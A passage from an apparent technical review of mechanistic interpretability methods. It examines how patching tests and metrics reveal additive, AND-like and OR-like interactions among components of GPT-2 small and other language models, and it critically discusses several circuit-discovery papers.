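Probability is continuous, but it can also produce apparent gates. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability of an answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Suppose two components each add 2 to the margin between two possible answers. The probability of the right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−margin), which gives:

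| Margin with neither | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 2% | 12% | 50% | +28 |
| −2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 98% | −28 |

The components are additive in all three rows, yet on the probability scale they look AND-like, independent, or OR-like.

When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the last token of the subject appeared more important under probability than under the logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping in a different subject, their ratio for that token was 4.33 under probability and 1.22 under the logit difference. They also argue that probability can miss components that work against the answer. For example, when the probability is already near zero, such a component can hardly lower it further.

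Counting changed answers loses even more information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures patches on the indirect-object task by the fraction of the margin they remove, and notes that a patch can remove about half the margin while changing almost no answers. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous metrics for exploring and consider accuracy better for confirming a finished circuit.

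They prefer the logit difference because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it, whatever the other components are doing. But in denoising, the corrupted run favours the wrong name, so a patch that damages the model and makes the two names equally likely still scores a recovery of 0.5, although it restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem.

Measuring the margin doesn't remove every interaction either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested early MLP layers in GPT-2 small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the margin by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. The interaction term is −0.216, so the two layers partly compensate for each other. The name movers and their backups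 interact more strongly, since removing them together does almost twice the damage of the separate removals. Gong and colleagues found roughly additive effects for a random set of the same size. Addition therefore seems a good default for the margin, except where components respond to one another.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

When a group of components is small enough, researchers can measure every combination instead of guessing from single patches. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for two-hop questions. It starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed. This shows that the group matters, but not how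 much of it is needed.

Yavuz wrote 20 questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and tried them on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The analysis used the 10 or 11 questions per model where the model got both single lookups and the combined question right, with a margin of at least 1. The margin is the logit of the final answer ("Scar") minus that of the bridge entity ("Simba"). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, six by measured effect and six by estimated effect. The patch replaced the neurons' values at the last token with their values from the first-hop question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". Yavuz measured all 2^12 = 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

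| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions analysed | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset, by question | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| R² of the additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
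| Slope of the additive fit | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

An answer flips when the margin falls below zero. Patching twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. In 20 of the 28 flipped cases, no single neuron in the group was enough to flip the answer, so a search that patched one neuron at a time and recorded only the answer would have found none of these neurons. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subsets that flipped the answer had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models. The margin fell gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons.

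The additive fit predicts a subset's effect from the sum of its neurons' single effects. This sum explains most of the variation between subsets (R² of 0.84 to 0.90), but the slopes show that subsets typically did about a fifth less damage than the sum predicts. Joint damage below the sum corresponds to a positive interaction term, so the neurons are slightly AND-like for the original answer, even on the margin.

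Almost none of this is visible in pairs. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed from addition by more than Yavuz's cutoff, which was at least 5 percent of the full group's effect. But a group of 12 contains 66 pairs. If the group's effect were a fifth below the sum of its members' individual effects, and the shortfall were spread evenly across the pairs, each pair's share would be only 0.3 percent of that sum. Interactions too small to detect in pairs could therefore add up to a noticeable shortfall in the group. The measurements were also coarse, with numerical noise of up to 0.5 logits.

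It is easy to get the direction of the disjoint subsets wrong. A subset that flips the answer is a breaking set for "Scar". Suppose {A, B} and {C, D} both flip it. "Scar" then survives only if at least one of A and B is intact and at least one of C and D is intact:

"Scar" = (A OR B) AND (C OR D).

Patching both A and B flips the answer, and so does patching both C and D. The two subsets are therefore AND-like for the original answer and OR-like for the flip. Finding several such subsets means that the answer can fail in several ways, not that the model has several ways of arriving at "Scar".

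If effects only add up and the answer flips when their sum exceeds the clean margin, two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer need a combined effect of more than twice that margin. This is easier to reach when the margin is small, so disjoint subsets should be more common when the model is unsure. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of 13 with a margin of 4 or more. This is weak evidence for the pattern, because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen and the two groups contain different questions.

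But addition can't be the whole explanation. On the seven questions included for all three models, patching all 12 neurons in Gemma lowered the margin by a median of 1.80 times its clean value. Five of the seven had disjoint flipping subsets, so at least two of those five must have had a total effect of 1.80 or less, below the 2 that pure addition requires. Unless other neurons in the group pushed the opposite way, the second subset lowered the margin less once the first was patched. This fits the slopes below one.

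These results apply to the 12 selected neurons and the last token of the prompt. Yavuz notes that the selection favours neurons with strong effects of their own and may miss neurons that matter only in combination, which would make the group look more additive than the model is. Part of the effect also comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than transferring "Simba", because patching in values from the combined version of a different question typically lowered the margin by 85 to 92 percent of its clean value.

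### When the neurons supply a constant

In a separate experiment, Yavuz shows how a group of neurons can pass all the usual checks without carrying any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Zero-ablating 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27 percent, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects added up almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, slope = 1.00). Ablating the same neurons on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24 percent.

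But replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by at most 1 percent. Zero ablation had removed activations that hardly varied between questions. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, while their typical size was 2.53.

In a sum with a threshold, adding a constant like this has the same effect as shifting the threshold. The neurons don't help distinguish Paris from Stockholm, but removing them changes how much the other components must contribute to reach the threshold. Zero ablation can therefore make a component look necessary when it only helps set that amount, whereas noising leaves the constant in place and tests what varies between prompts.

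The choice of metric also affects the result here. Yavuz first planned to count a subset as effective if it removed half of the clean margin, but none of the 4,096 subsets did. After switching the criterion to half of the full group's effect, Yavuz found between 15 and 306 minimal subsets per question.

### Two subgraphs with little in common

If many small contributions feed one decision, whole circuits might also be interchangeable. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for different sets of connections that can perform the indirect-object task. They used an isolation test, keeping the selected connections and setting all others to zero. Their search adjusts an on-off switch for every connection and penalizes reuse of connections from earlier solutions.

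It found two subgraphs, one with 1,158 connections and one with 1,289, that both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either, or 4.1 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice what chance would give. The percentages they report imply about 32,500 connections in total, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

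How different the two subgraphs are also depends on what counts as a component, because they connect mostly the same parts in different ways. If we count attention heads and MLP layers instead of connections, the subgraphs overlap by 64 percent. But each subgraph uses around 70 percent of these parts, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 percent.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The solutions averaged 929 connections and 99.6 percent accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 solutions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs don't converge on a common core, but the 11 shared connections are strong evidence that some connections are special. If each run had picked its 3 percent of connections at random, the expected number shared by all 20 would be far below one in a trillion trillion, and the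 search also penalized reusing connections. These 11 connections alone gave more than 90 percent accuracy.

How much the solutions agree again depends on the metric. Chen and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, an existing search method, with two different goals. The least similar pair of solutions overlapped by 6 percent when the subgraph only had to prefer the right name. This rose to 34 percent when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all words, which is a stricter requirement than choosing between two names.

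Some of the variation comes from the search procedure. As in the toy OR gate, ACDC returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it tested heads within a layer.

### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many solutions:

1. Treat the model as approximately linear, so that each connection adds a fixed amount to each logit on each prompt. The output of a subgraph is then a constant plus a sum over its connections.
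2. Divide the space of possible outputs into boxes with sides of length δ. If no connection contributes more than B to any logit, the outputs of all subgraphs with s connections fit into at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D boxes, where D is the number of prompts times the number of logits and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. If there are more subgraphs than boxes, two of them must share a box and have nearly the same output. If there are enough more, some pair in the same box also has few connections in common.
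4. If the right answer leads by γ and no logit moves by as much as γ/2, the answer stays the same.

The threshold matters at the last step. With a margin of 3.56, the logits for "Mary" and "John" can each move almost 1.78 toward the other before "Mary" loses its lead, so two subgraphs can produce different logits and still give the same answer.

However, two subgraphs that share a box agree with each other, but both could be wrong. The proof connects them to the full model by assuming that pruned versions produce logits close to the full model's, which is much of what it would need to show. The number of boxes, K, also grows very fast with the number of prompts. In the proof's simplified count, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 connections, so it has at most 2^156 subgraphs. Each of the D dimensions needs at least two boxes, so K is at least 2^D, and the guarantee is lost by the time D reaches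 156, which is 78 prompts at two logits per prompt. The argument makes multiple solutions plausible, but the evidence that they exist comes from the searches.

### Three connections, any two of which are enough

Starting from the 11 shared connections, Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest subgraph that still worked and found one with only three connections: from the input to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. This subgraph alone chose the right name on 86.7 percent of prompts.

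They then removed the same connections from the full model, leaving everything else intact:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| none | 100.0% |
| input to MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 to head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| head 10.7 to output | 99.8% |
| any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

This is a two-out-of-three pattern, like the majority vote described earlier. Removing one connection has almost no effect, and restoring one after removing all three raises accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Both single-connection tests therefore miss the three connections, which together determine most of the answers.

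In a simple chain, removing any one connection would do as much damage as removing all three. Once head 10.7 has lost its direct connection to the output, its value input can matter only through the few components after the head. It is therefore especially odd that removing this input as well, so that the last two connections are gone, lowers accuracy from 99.8 to 31.6 percent.

A sum with a threshold could explain part of the pattern. If each removal lowers the margin by a similar amount, one might leave it positive and two might make it negative. But then a third removal should flip more answers, and accuracy hardly changes between two removals and three. Measuring the margin for all eight combinations would show whether there is a majority gate here. Until then, the table's result is surprising, and someone should reproduce it before building on it.

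### Whether these are more than backups

Chen and colleagues argue that their findings go beyond backup heads, because backups are largely inactive until something fails, while the alternative subgraphs are all active in normal operation. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because before the knockout the backup name movers already contribute about a third as much as they do after it.

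Many solutions can exist without any backup. Suppose 20 components each add 1 and the answer needs a total of at least 5. Any five components are enough, which gives 15,504 sufficient sets of five, and up to four of these sets can have no components in common. All 20 components are active in every clean run, and none changes its contribution when another is removed. Calling these sets 15,504 mechanisms would be misleading, because they all contribute to the same sum.

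The two large subgraphs don't fit this picture either. In the example, removing one set of five leaves 15 components, which is more than enough. When Chen and colleagues removed either subgraph from the model, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet removing the first subgraph leaves 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 connections in place. If the two were independent alternatives joined by an OR, the second should have maintained the behaviour. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or connections outside both subgraphs favour the wrong name when they are no longer set to zero. The search also favours this outcome, because its objective rewards subgraphs whose removal destroys the behaviour.

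The isolation test also can't establish that a subgraph works the same way in the intact model. In the intact model, head 10.7 works against the right answer by suppressing "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that for 85 percent of the vocabulary, the attended word is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. In the three-connection subgraph, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to all earlier words. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head should suppress "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If this is what happens, the subgraph solves the task by counting names, using a head that normally works against the right answer.

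Chen and colleagues give another argument that the three connections are not essential. Without these connections, their search found no subgraph that was accurate on the full task, but it did find accurate ones when they split the task by word order. However, this split makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in the sentence in one half and always the second name in the other. A subgraph could score perfectly on its half by copying the name in the right position, without detecting that "John" occurs twice.

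Different subgraphs can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (which shares an author with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where ablations confirmed that the rules used different parts, the tests found differences in both structure and function.

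A similar comparison could separate the indirect-object subgraphs by what they compute. For example, a sentence could mention Mary three times and John twice, with John as the giver. A subgraph that suppresses the more frequent name should then output "John", while one that identifies the recipient should still output "Mary".

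## Circuits that combine both gates

The indirect-object circuit contains both kinds of gate, because some groups of heads can replace each other (OR) while others have to work together (AND).

### The circuit as a formula

Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 heads into seven groups. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", six of the groups help to produce "Mary":

- Duplicate-token heads (D, three heads) act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
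- Previous-token heads (P, two heads) copy "John" one position forward, onto "went".
- Induction heads (I, four heads) also act at the second "John". They find "went", which now carries a copy of "John", and so provide another pointer to the first "John".
- S-inhibition heads (S, four heads) act at the final "to". They collect the pointer from the second "John" and pass it to the name movers, which then avoid "John".
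- Name movers (N, three heads) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Backup name movers (B, eight heads) take over some of this work when the name movers are missing.

The seventh group, the two negative name movers, works against "Mary". If we leave it out and treat every other group as a switch that is either on or off, the circuit becomes

"Mary" = (D OR (P AND I)) AND S AND (N OR B).

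This is an idealisation that condenses the description by Wang and colleagues, who didn't write the circuit this way. It also omits the MLP layers, which the model needs. Removing the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the margin. Removing any one of the other eleven makes little difference, but removing all eleven together lowers the margin to −1.1.

The same formula can be written as

(D OR P) AND (D OR I) AND S AND (N OR B),

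where each term is one of the smallest breaking sets: {D, P}, {D, I}, {S} and {N, B}. The smallest sets that can produce "Mary" in isolation are {D, S, N}, {D, S, B}, {P, I, S, N} and {P, I, S, B}. The first of these has only ten heads, so an ideal version of this circuit could do its job with fewer than half of its members.

### What the two tests should find

According to the formula, noising should find only the S-inhibition heads, because every other group has a substitute. Noising the previous-token heads also disables the induction heads, but the duplicate-token heads still provide a pointer.

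The prediction for denoising depends on the corrupted sentence, because the name movers also need a "Mary" to copy. Suppose only the giver changes, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing in the sentence favors "Mary" over "John". Restoring the duplicate-token heads supplies the pointer to "John", the later heads recompute, and the model predicts "Mary" again. Restoring the induction, S-inhibition or name mover heads also works, as in a plain chain. The relevant output of the previous-token heads comes from positions before the changed word, so it is the same in both runs and patching it has no effect.

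If all three names change, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", a restored pointer steers the name movers away from "Tom", so they copy "Anna". The margin between "Mary" and "John" stays near zero because only the name movers' own output contains "Mary".

| Group | Noising | Denoising, only the giver changed | Denoising, all names changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token | no effect | restores | no effect |
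| Previous-token | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Induction | no effect | restores | no effect |
| S-inhibition | breaks | restores | no effect |
| Name movers | no effect | restores | restores |
| Ideal backups | no effect | no effect | no effect |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both tests on single heads with all three names changed. Their denoising results fit the last column. Restoring an S-inhibition head changed the margin by between −0.02 and +0.25, and the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads had effects close to zero, compared with 2.575 for name mover 9.9. Their noising results don't fit, because noising should have missed the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads if they formed an OR gate. Instead, all nine were among the 26 highest-ranked heads, and induction head 5.5 came second.

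### Where the knockouts depart from the formula

An appendix by Wang and colleagues points the same way. They isolated the circuit, which then had a margin of 2.62, and removed one group at a time:

| Group removed | Prediction | Remaining margin | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token | no effect | 0.60 | 77% |
| Previous-token | no effect | 1.31 | 50% |
| Induction | no effect | 0.97 | 63% |
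| S-inhibition | breaks | 0.24 | 91% |
| Name movers | no effect | 2.11 | 19% |

The last two rows are close to the prediction, but the first three are not. Removing the duplicate-token heads causes a loss of 2.02 and removing the induction heads causes a loss of 1.65, for a total of 3.67. Wang and colleagues don't report the effect of removing both. If the joint loss is about the same as the loss from removing the S-inhibition heads, which read from both groups, it is 2.38 and the interaction term is 3.67 − 2.38 = +1.29. That would make the two groups AND-like, the opposite of the formula's assumption. One possible reason is that the induction heads also use the output of the duplicate-token heads, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* reports.

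The evidence for the AND gates in the formula is stronger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed an S-inhibition head together with a duplicate-token, previous-token or induction head. In all 36 such pairs, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses, as expected if one head depends on the other. The dependence is only partial, however. If the induction heads were useless without the previous-token heads, removing either group should cause the same loss, but removing the previous-token heads causes about a fifth less.

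The appendix also lists the margin when only one head in a group is left, which shows how heads combine within the group. With all four S-inhibition heads missing, restoring a single one adds 0.77, 0.68, 0.62 or 0.19 to the margin. These gains sum to 2.26, close to the 2.38 gained by restoring all four. The S-inhibition heads' contributions are therefore roughly additive, which the formula doesn't show because it represents all four with a single switch, S. The three duplicate-token heads are mildly OR-like, since their separate gains sum to 2.81, more than their joint gain of 2.02. In a perfect OR gate, the sum would be three times the joint gain.

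What the S-inhibition heads pass on is also close to a sum. Wang and colleagues identified two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. They replaced the heads' output with output from sentences in which one or both signals were different, and found that

margin ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

Here each signal is 1 if it is the original and −1 if it points to "Mary" instead, and the name signal is 0 if it concerns an unrelated name. The margin was 3.55 with both signals original, 1.77 with only the position signal original, −0.99 with only the name signal original, and −3.16 with neither. The interaction term is 3.55 − 1.77 + 0.99 − 3.16 = −0.39, which is small beside the total change of 6.71. The position signal alone determines the margin's sign, so a researcher who recorded only the answer would conclude that the name signal plays no part.

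The last bracket, N OR B, also needs qualifying. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the effect of removing each backup head before and after removing the name movers. For three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the effect changed by at most 0.02, so these heads contribute about the same with or without the name movers. The effects of less similar heads changed more. Head 10.2 went from adding 0.05 to the margin to adding 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering it by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

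### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging whether a circuit explains a behaviour well. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average margin when everything outside C is mean-ablated. "C \ K" means C without the components in K.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
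- Completeness requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every subset K of C, so that the circuit and the model respond alike when they lose the same components.
- Minimality requires that for every component v in C there is some set K, not containing v, for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. In other words, v must matter once some other components are gone.

They explain why the last two are needed with a toy model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR. Each circuit is a chain, so it fails if it loses any component. Let F be 1 if the model performs the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

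C₁ is perfectly faithful, because F(C₁) = F(M) = 1, but it isn't complete. If K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, so F(C₁ \ K) = 0. The model still has C₂, so F(M \ K) = 1. The incompleteness score is therefore 1, the highest possible.

The combination of C₁ and C₂ is complete and minimal, although no component is individually necessary. If v is a component of C₁ and K is all of C₂, removing K leaves C₁, which works with v and fails without it, so the minimality score is 1. If K were empty, the score would be 0, because C₂ would still work without v. Minimality therefore tests whether a component is necessary once its possible substitutes have been removed.

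The real circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, which corresponds to the 87 percent recovery mentioned earlier. It passes the minimality test, but some heads barely do. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, for example, each change the margin by only 0.04, and only after all the name movers and negative heads are removed.

The 26 heads have too many subsets to test completeness on all of them, so Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each of the groups. Every incompleteness score was small. They then built subsets one head at a time, looking for large effects, and found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original margin. Removing the same few heads from both the circuit and the model can therefore make them differ by almost the whole effect that the circuit is supposed to explain.

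The formula can't explain these failures. The four listed sets combine heads from different groups. For example, {10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11} contains a negative head, an induction head and both previous-token heads. None of the four contains a whole breaking set, so under the formula both the circuit and the model should still work. The missing structure must involve single heads within the groups or components outside the circuit.

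Gong and colleagues used a narrower completeness test, in which K is always the three name movers. They compared how much margin the model and the circuit lose when these heads are removed:

incompleteness = |[F(M) − F(M \ K)] − [F(C) − F(C \ K)]|.

The circuit without its backups scored 0.47 and the documented circuit scored 0.30. Adding eight heads selected by the paper's method lowered the score of the circuit without backups to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Eight heads selected by a cruder method lowered it to 0.18, but removing them reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less well than removing the heads selected by the paper's method. Matching the model's loss on one knockout is therefore not enough to show that a circuit contains the right heads.

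The faithfulness score also depends on how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the test slightly in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions where the circuit is supposed to act, the median score was well above 100 percent. This version best matches the original hypothesis, which specifies connections between heads. Scores were lower when they ablated every position, or when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of means. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

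Miller and colleagues found that the score rises with the number of sentences used to compute the means. This might explain why the knockouts in the appendix start from 2.62, or 74 percent of the model's margin, instead of the 3.10 used for the headline figure.

### Heads that work against the answer

A circuit can also score high on faithfulness because it omits heads it should include. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler 13-head circuit made up of the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads, plus two induction and two duplicate-token heads. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. But it has no backup heads, so it fails the completeness test when the name movers are removed.

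The simpler circuit can match the model with half as many heads partly because it omits the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. Removing these two from the isolated full circuit raises the margin from 2.62 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads reduce the penalty for mistakes by making the model's predictions less confident. Later work on copy suppression gave a more specific account of head 10.7.

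Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem for judging circuits. A researcher could find half of the helpful components, miss all the harmful ones, and appear to have recovered the full behaviour. One proposed remedy is to compare the model's probabilities for all words using KL divergence, which penalises a circuit for being too confident as well as too weak. However, this measure also registers many changes unrelated to the task.

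The two negative heads also interact, and are slightly OR-like in how they suppress "Mary". Removing 10.7 alone raises the margin by 0.65 and removing 11.10 alone raises it by 0.51, but removing both raises it by 1.45, more than the sum of 1.16. Head 11.10 is in the later layer, so it probably suppresses "Mary" more strongly when 10.7 has not already suppressed it.

The negative heads' opposition also depends on the rest of the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed S-inhibition head 8.6, each negative head did half as much harm. So the S-inhibition heads help the name movers promote "Mary" and also enable the negative heads to suppress it. A formula made only of AND and OR can't represent this, because turning on a component in such a formula never makes the answer worse.

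The 118 heads outside the circuit cause the same difficulty. They push towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted but help when it is intact, since corrupting them alone lowered the margin by 1.44.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The formula above derived the test results from the functions of the heads. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, released in May 2025 and presented at NeurIPS that year, does the reverse and infers gates from test results. It considers the connections, or edges, from several "sender" components A₁, A₂, … to one "receiver" B. In an AND gate, B needs all of its senders, while in an OR gate it needs only one. The paper also defines an ADDER gate, B = A₁ + A₂ + …, in which each sender contributes separately to B.

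The edges a circuit needs depend on its purpose, as with the sufficient and breaking sets described earlier. A circuit that has to produce the behaviour on its own needs every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate. If removing the circuit has to destroy the behaviour, it needs every edge of each OR gate but only one edge of each AND gate. Both circuits need every ADDER edge because each one has its own effect.

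The paper calls the second goal "completeness", but this goal is narrower than the original criterion because it amounts to checking only the case in which K is the whole circuit.

The rule for breaking the behaviour doesn't extend to circuits with several layers. The paper illustrates the rule with an AND gate and an OR gate, each with two inputs, whose outputs meet in an ADDER. According to the rule, the smallest set of edges that destroys the behaviour consists of one AND edge, both OR edges and both ADDER edges. But cutting just the two ADDER edges is enough, because it disconnects everything else. The paper's proofs depend on each receiver being connected directly to the output, which isn't the case in this example.

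The paper labels the edges of a real model by running a circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. An edge is AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

The paper defines these labels by how the tests disagree, so the labels can't by themselves explain the disagreement. Ambiguities in the tests also carry over to the labels. A plain chain passes both tests, so its edges would count as ADDER edges even though nothing is added. A two-out-of-three gate passes neither test and would go unlabelled. A component that steadily works against the answer fits none of the three definitions, but it would also count as an ADDER because the search records only the size of a change, not its direction. The labels also depend on the corrupted prompt. Noising ranked induction head 5.5 second when Vaidyanathan and colleagues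 used three unrelated names, but with swapped names it ranked none of the four induction heads in the top 26.

### Removing one edge and removing two

The evidence that the labels describe real gates therefore has to come from another experiment. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the paper removed either one or two edges leading to the same receiver, repeated this 30 times per receiver, and measured the change in KL divergence. For ideal gates with two inputs, the expected damage is:

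| Gate | One edge removed | Two edges removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | all | all |
| OR | none | all |
| ADDER | part | all |

Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

Part of this result follows from how the edges are labelled. An edge gets the OR label because noising didn't find it, so removing it alone should have little effect. The result for AND edges is more informative, because the labelling doesn't guarantee that a second removal has so little further effect.

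Measuring damage with KL divergence can also make simple addition look OR-like. Near the intact model, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two edges contribute equally and additively, removing both changes the logits twice as much as removing one, which makes the divergence roughly four times as large. Removing one edge therefore causes only about a quarter of the joint damage. Repeating the test on the margin would avoid this.

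The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps far more than the denoising search, many ADDER edges will appear only in the noising set and be mislabeled as AND. The paper therefore assumes that the two sets should be about equal in size. To justify this, it varied the denoising set from 60 to 140 edges against a noising set of 100, and found acceptable scores when the sizes were similar. But it computed those scores from the same comparison between removing one edge and removing two, so the removal test is not fully independent of the labels it is meant to check.

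The assumption also forces the AND and OR counts to be equal whenever the two searches keep the same number of edges. Suppose each search keeps 100 edges and 40 appear in both. Then 60 edges must be classified as AND and 60 as OR, whatever the model contains. In the paper's experiments, the greedy search ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of all three types, while Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, gave many more ADDER edges. Since the proportions change with the search method, they don't measure how common each gate is in the model.

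### What the labelled gates connect

Better evidence comes from comparing the labels with the head functions that Wang and colleagues had identified independently. The AND edges found by ACDC mostly combined input from heads with different functions. One name mover, for example, received input from both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR edges into a receiver almost always came from heads with the same function, as when several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. ADDER edges often came from MLP layers and tended to span more layers. The final output added up the contributions of the three name movers.

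This pattern makes sense, since heads can replace each other only if they do the same job. The labelling procedure didn't use the heads' functions, so the agreement isn't circular. However, it comes from one task in one small model, and it doesn't show that heads with the same function always form an OR gate. In the knockouts above, for example, the effects of the four S-inhibition heads were almost purely additive.

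One of the paper's examples is also hard to reconcile with its corrupted prompt. The paper reports an AND gate in which an induction head needs both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and cites this as support for the usual account of induction. But the example corrupted prompt changes only the giver's name. The previous-token heads copy the first "John" onto "went" before that name appears, so this step is identical in both runs and patching it can't have an effect. If the experiment used prompts like this, the edge must matter through a later position, which the usual account doesn't describe.

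The paper also reports that replacing whole ADDER gates affected the output most on all three tasks, while replacing AND and OR gates had similar, smaller effects. This agrees with the additive behaviour of the S-inhibition heads and their two signals. But the labelling method makes this result more likely, because an edge with a large effect is more likely to pass the cutoff in both tests. Name mover 9.9, with its scores of 0.294 and 2.575, would count as an ADDER at a cutoff of 0.2 and as part of an OR gate at a cutoff of 0.5. Some of the strongest "ADDER" edges may therefore be OR-like or AND-like edges with large effects.

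### What combining the tests improves

At the same number of edges, removing a circuit found by combining noising and denoising in one search damaged the behaviour more than removing a circuit found by noising alone. The combined search also produced circuits that varied less across 30 runs with different random seeds. For 1,000-edge circuits on the indirect-object task, it reduced the average number of differences between two runs by about 90 with Edge Pruning and 22 with ACDC. We would expect circuits found by noising alone to vary more if each run kept a different edge of the same OR gates, which is one source of the low-overlap circuits described in the previous section.

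It did not make the circuits noticeably more faithful, except with the gradient-based method, which misses OR edges completely when it uses noising. The paper therefore acknowledges that its contribution is mainly theoretical, and suggests using the gates to determine whether two tasks place conflicting demands on the same edge.

*CLUE* (2025) later adopted this idea, using logical circuits to decide which parts of a model to change when removing unwanted knowledge. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, also adopted it. They fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and translated their circuits into logical clauses like the four terms of the rewritten formula above. A program then counted how many clauses from two tasks could not hold at the same time. In such a calculation, an OR edge can be dropped as long as an alternative remains, but an AND edge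 can't. A wrong label therefore changes which edges appear to conflict, and even a contribution that only adds a little to a sum has to be classed as AND or OR.

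## Which test should define what a component does

If noising and denoising define the labels AND and OR, a label can't tell us more about a component than the tests already did. To say what a component contributes, a researcher has to choose a definition, and the choice affects which components count. Five definitions are in use or follow naturally from the tests. A component contributes to a behaviour if

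1. it is individually necessary,
2. it is individually sufficient,
3. it is either of these,
4. it becomes necessary after the removal of some other components, or
5. it belongs to a minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that produces the behaviour although no smaller part of it does.

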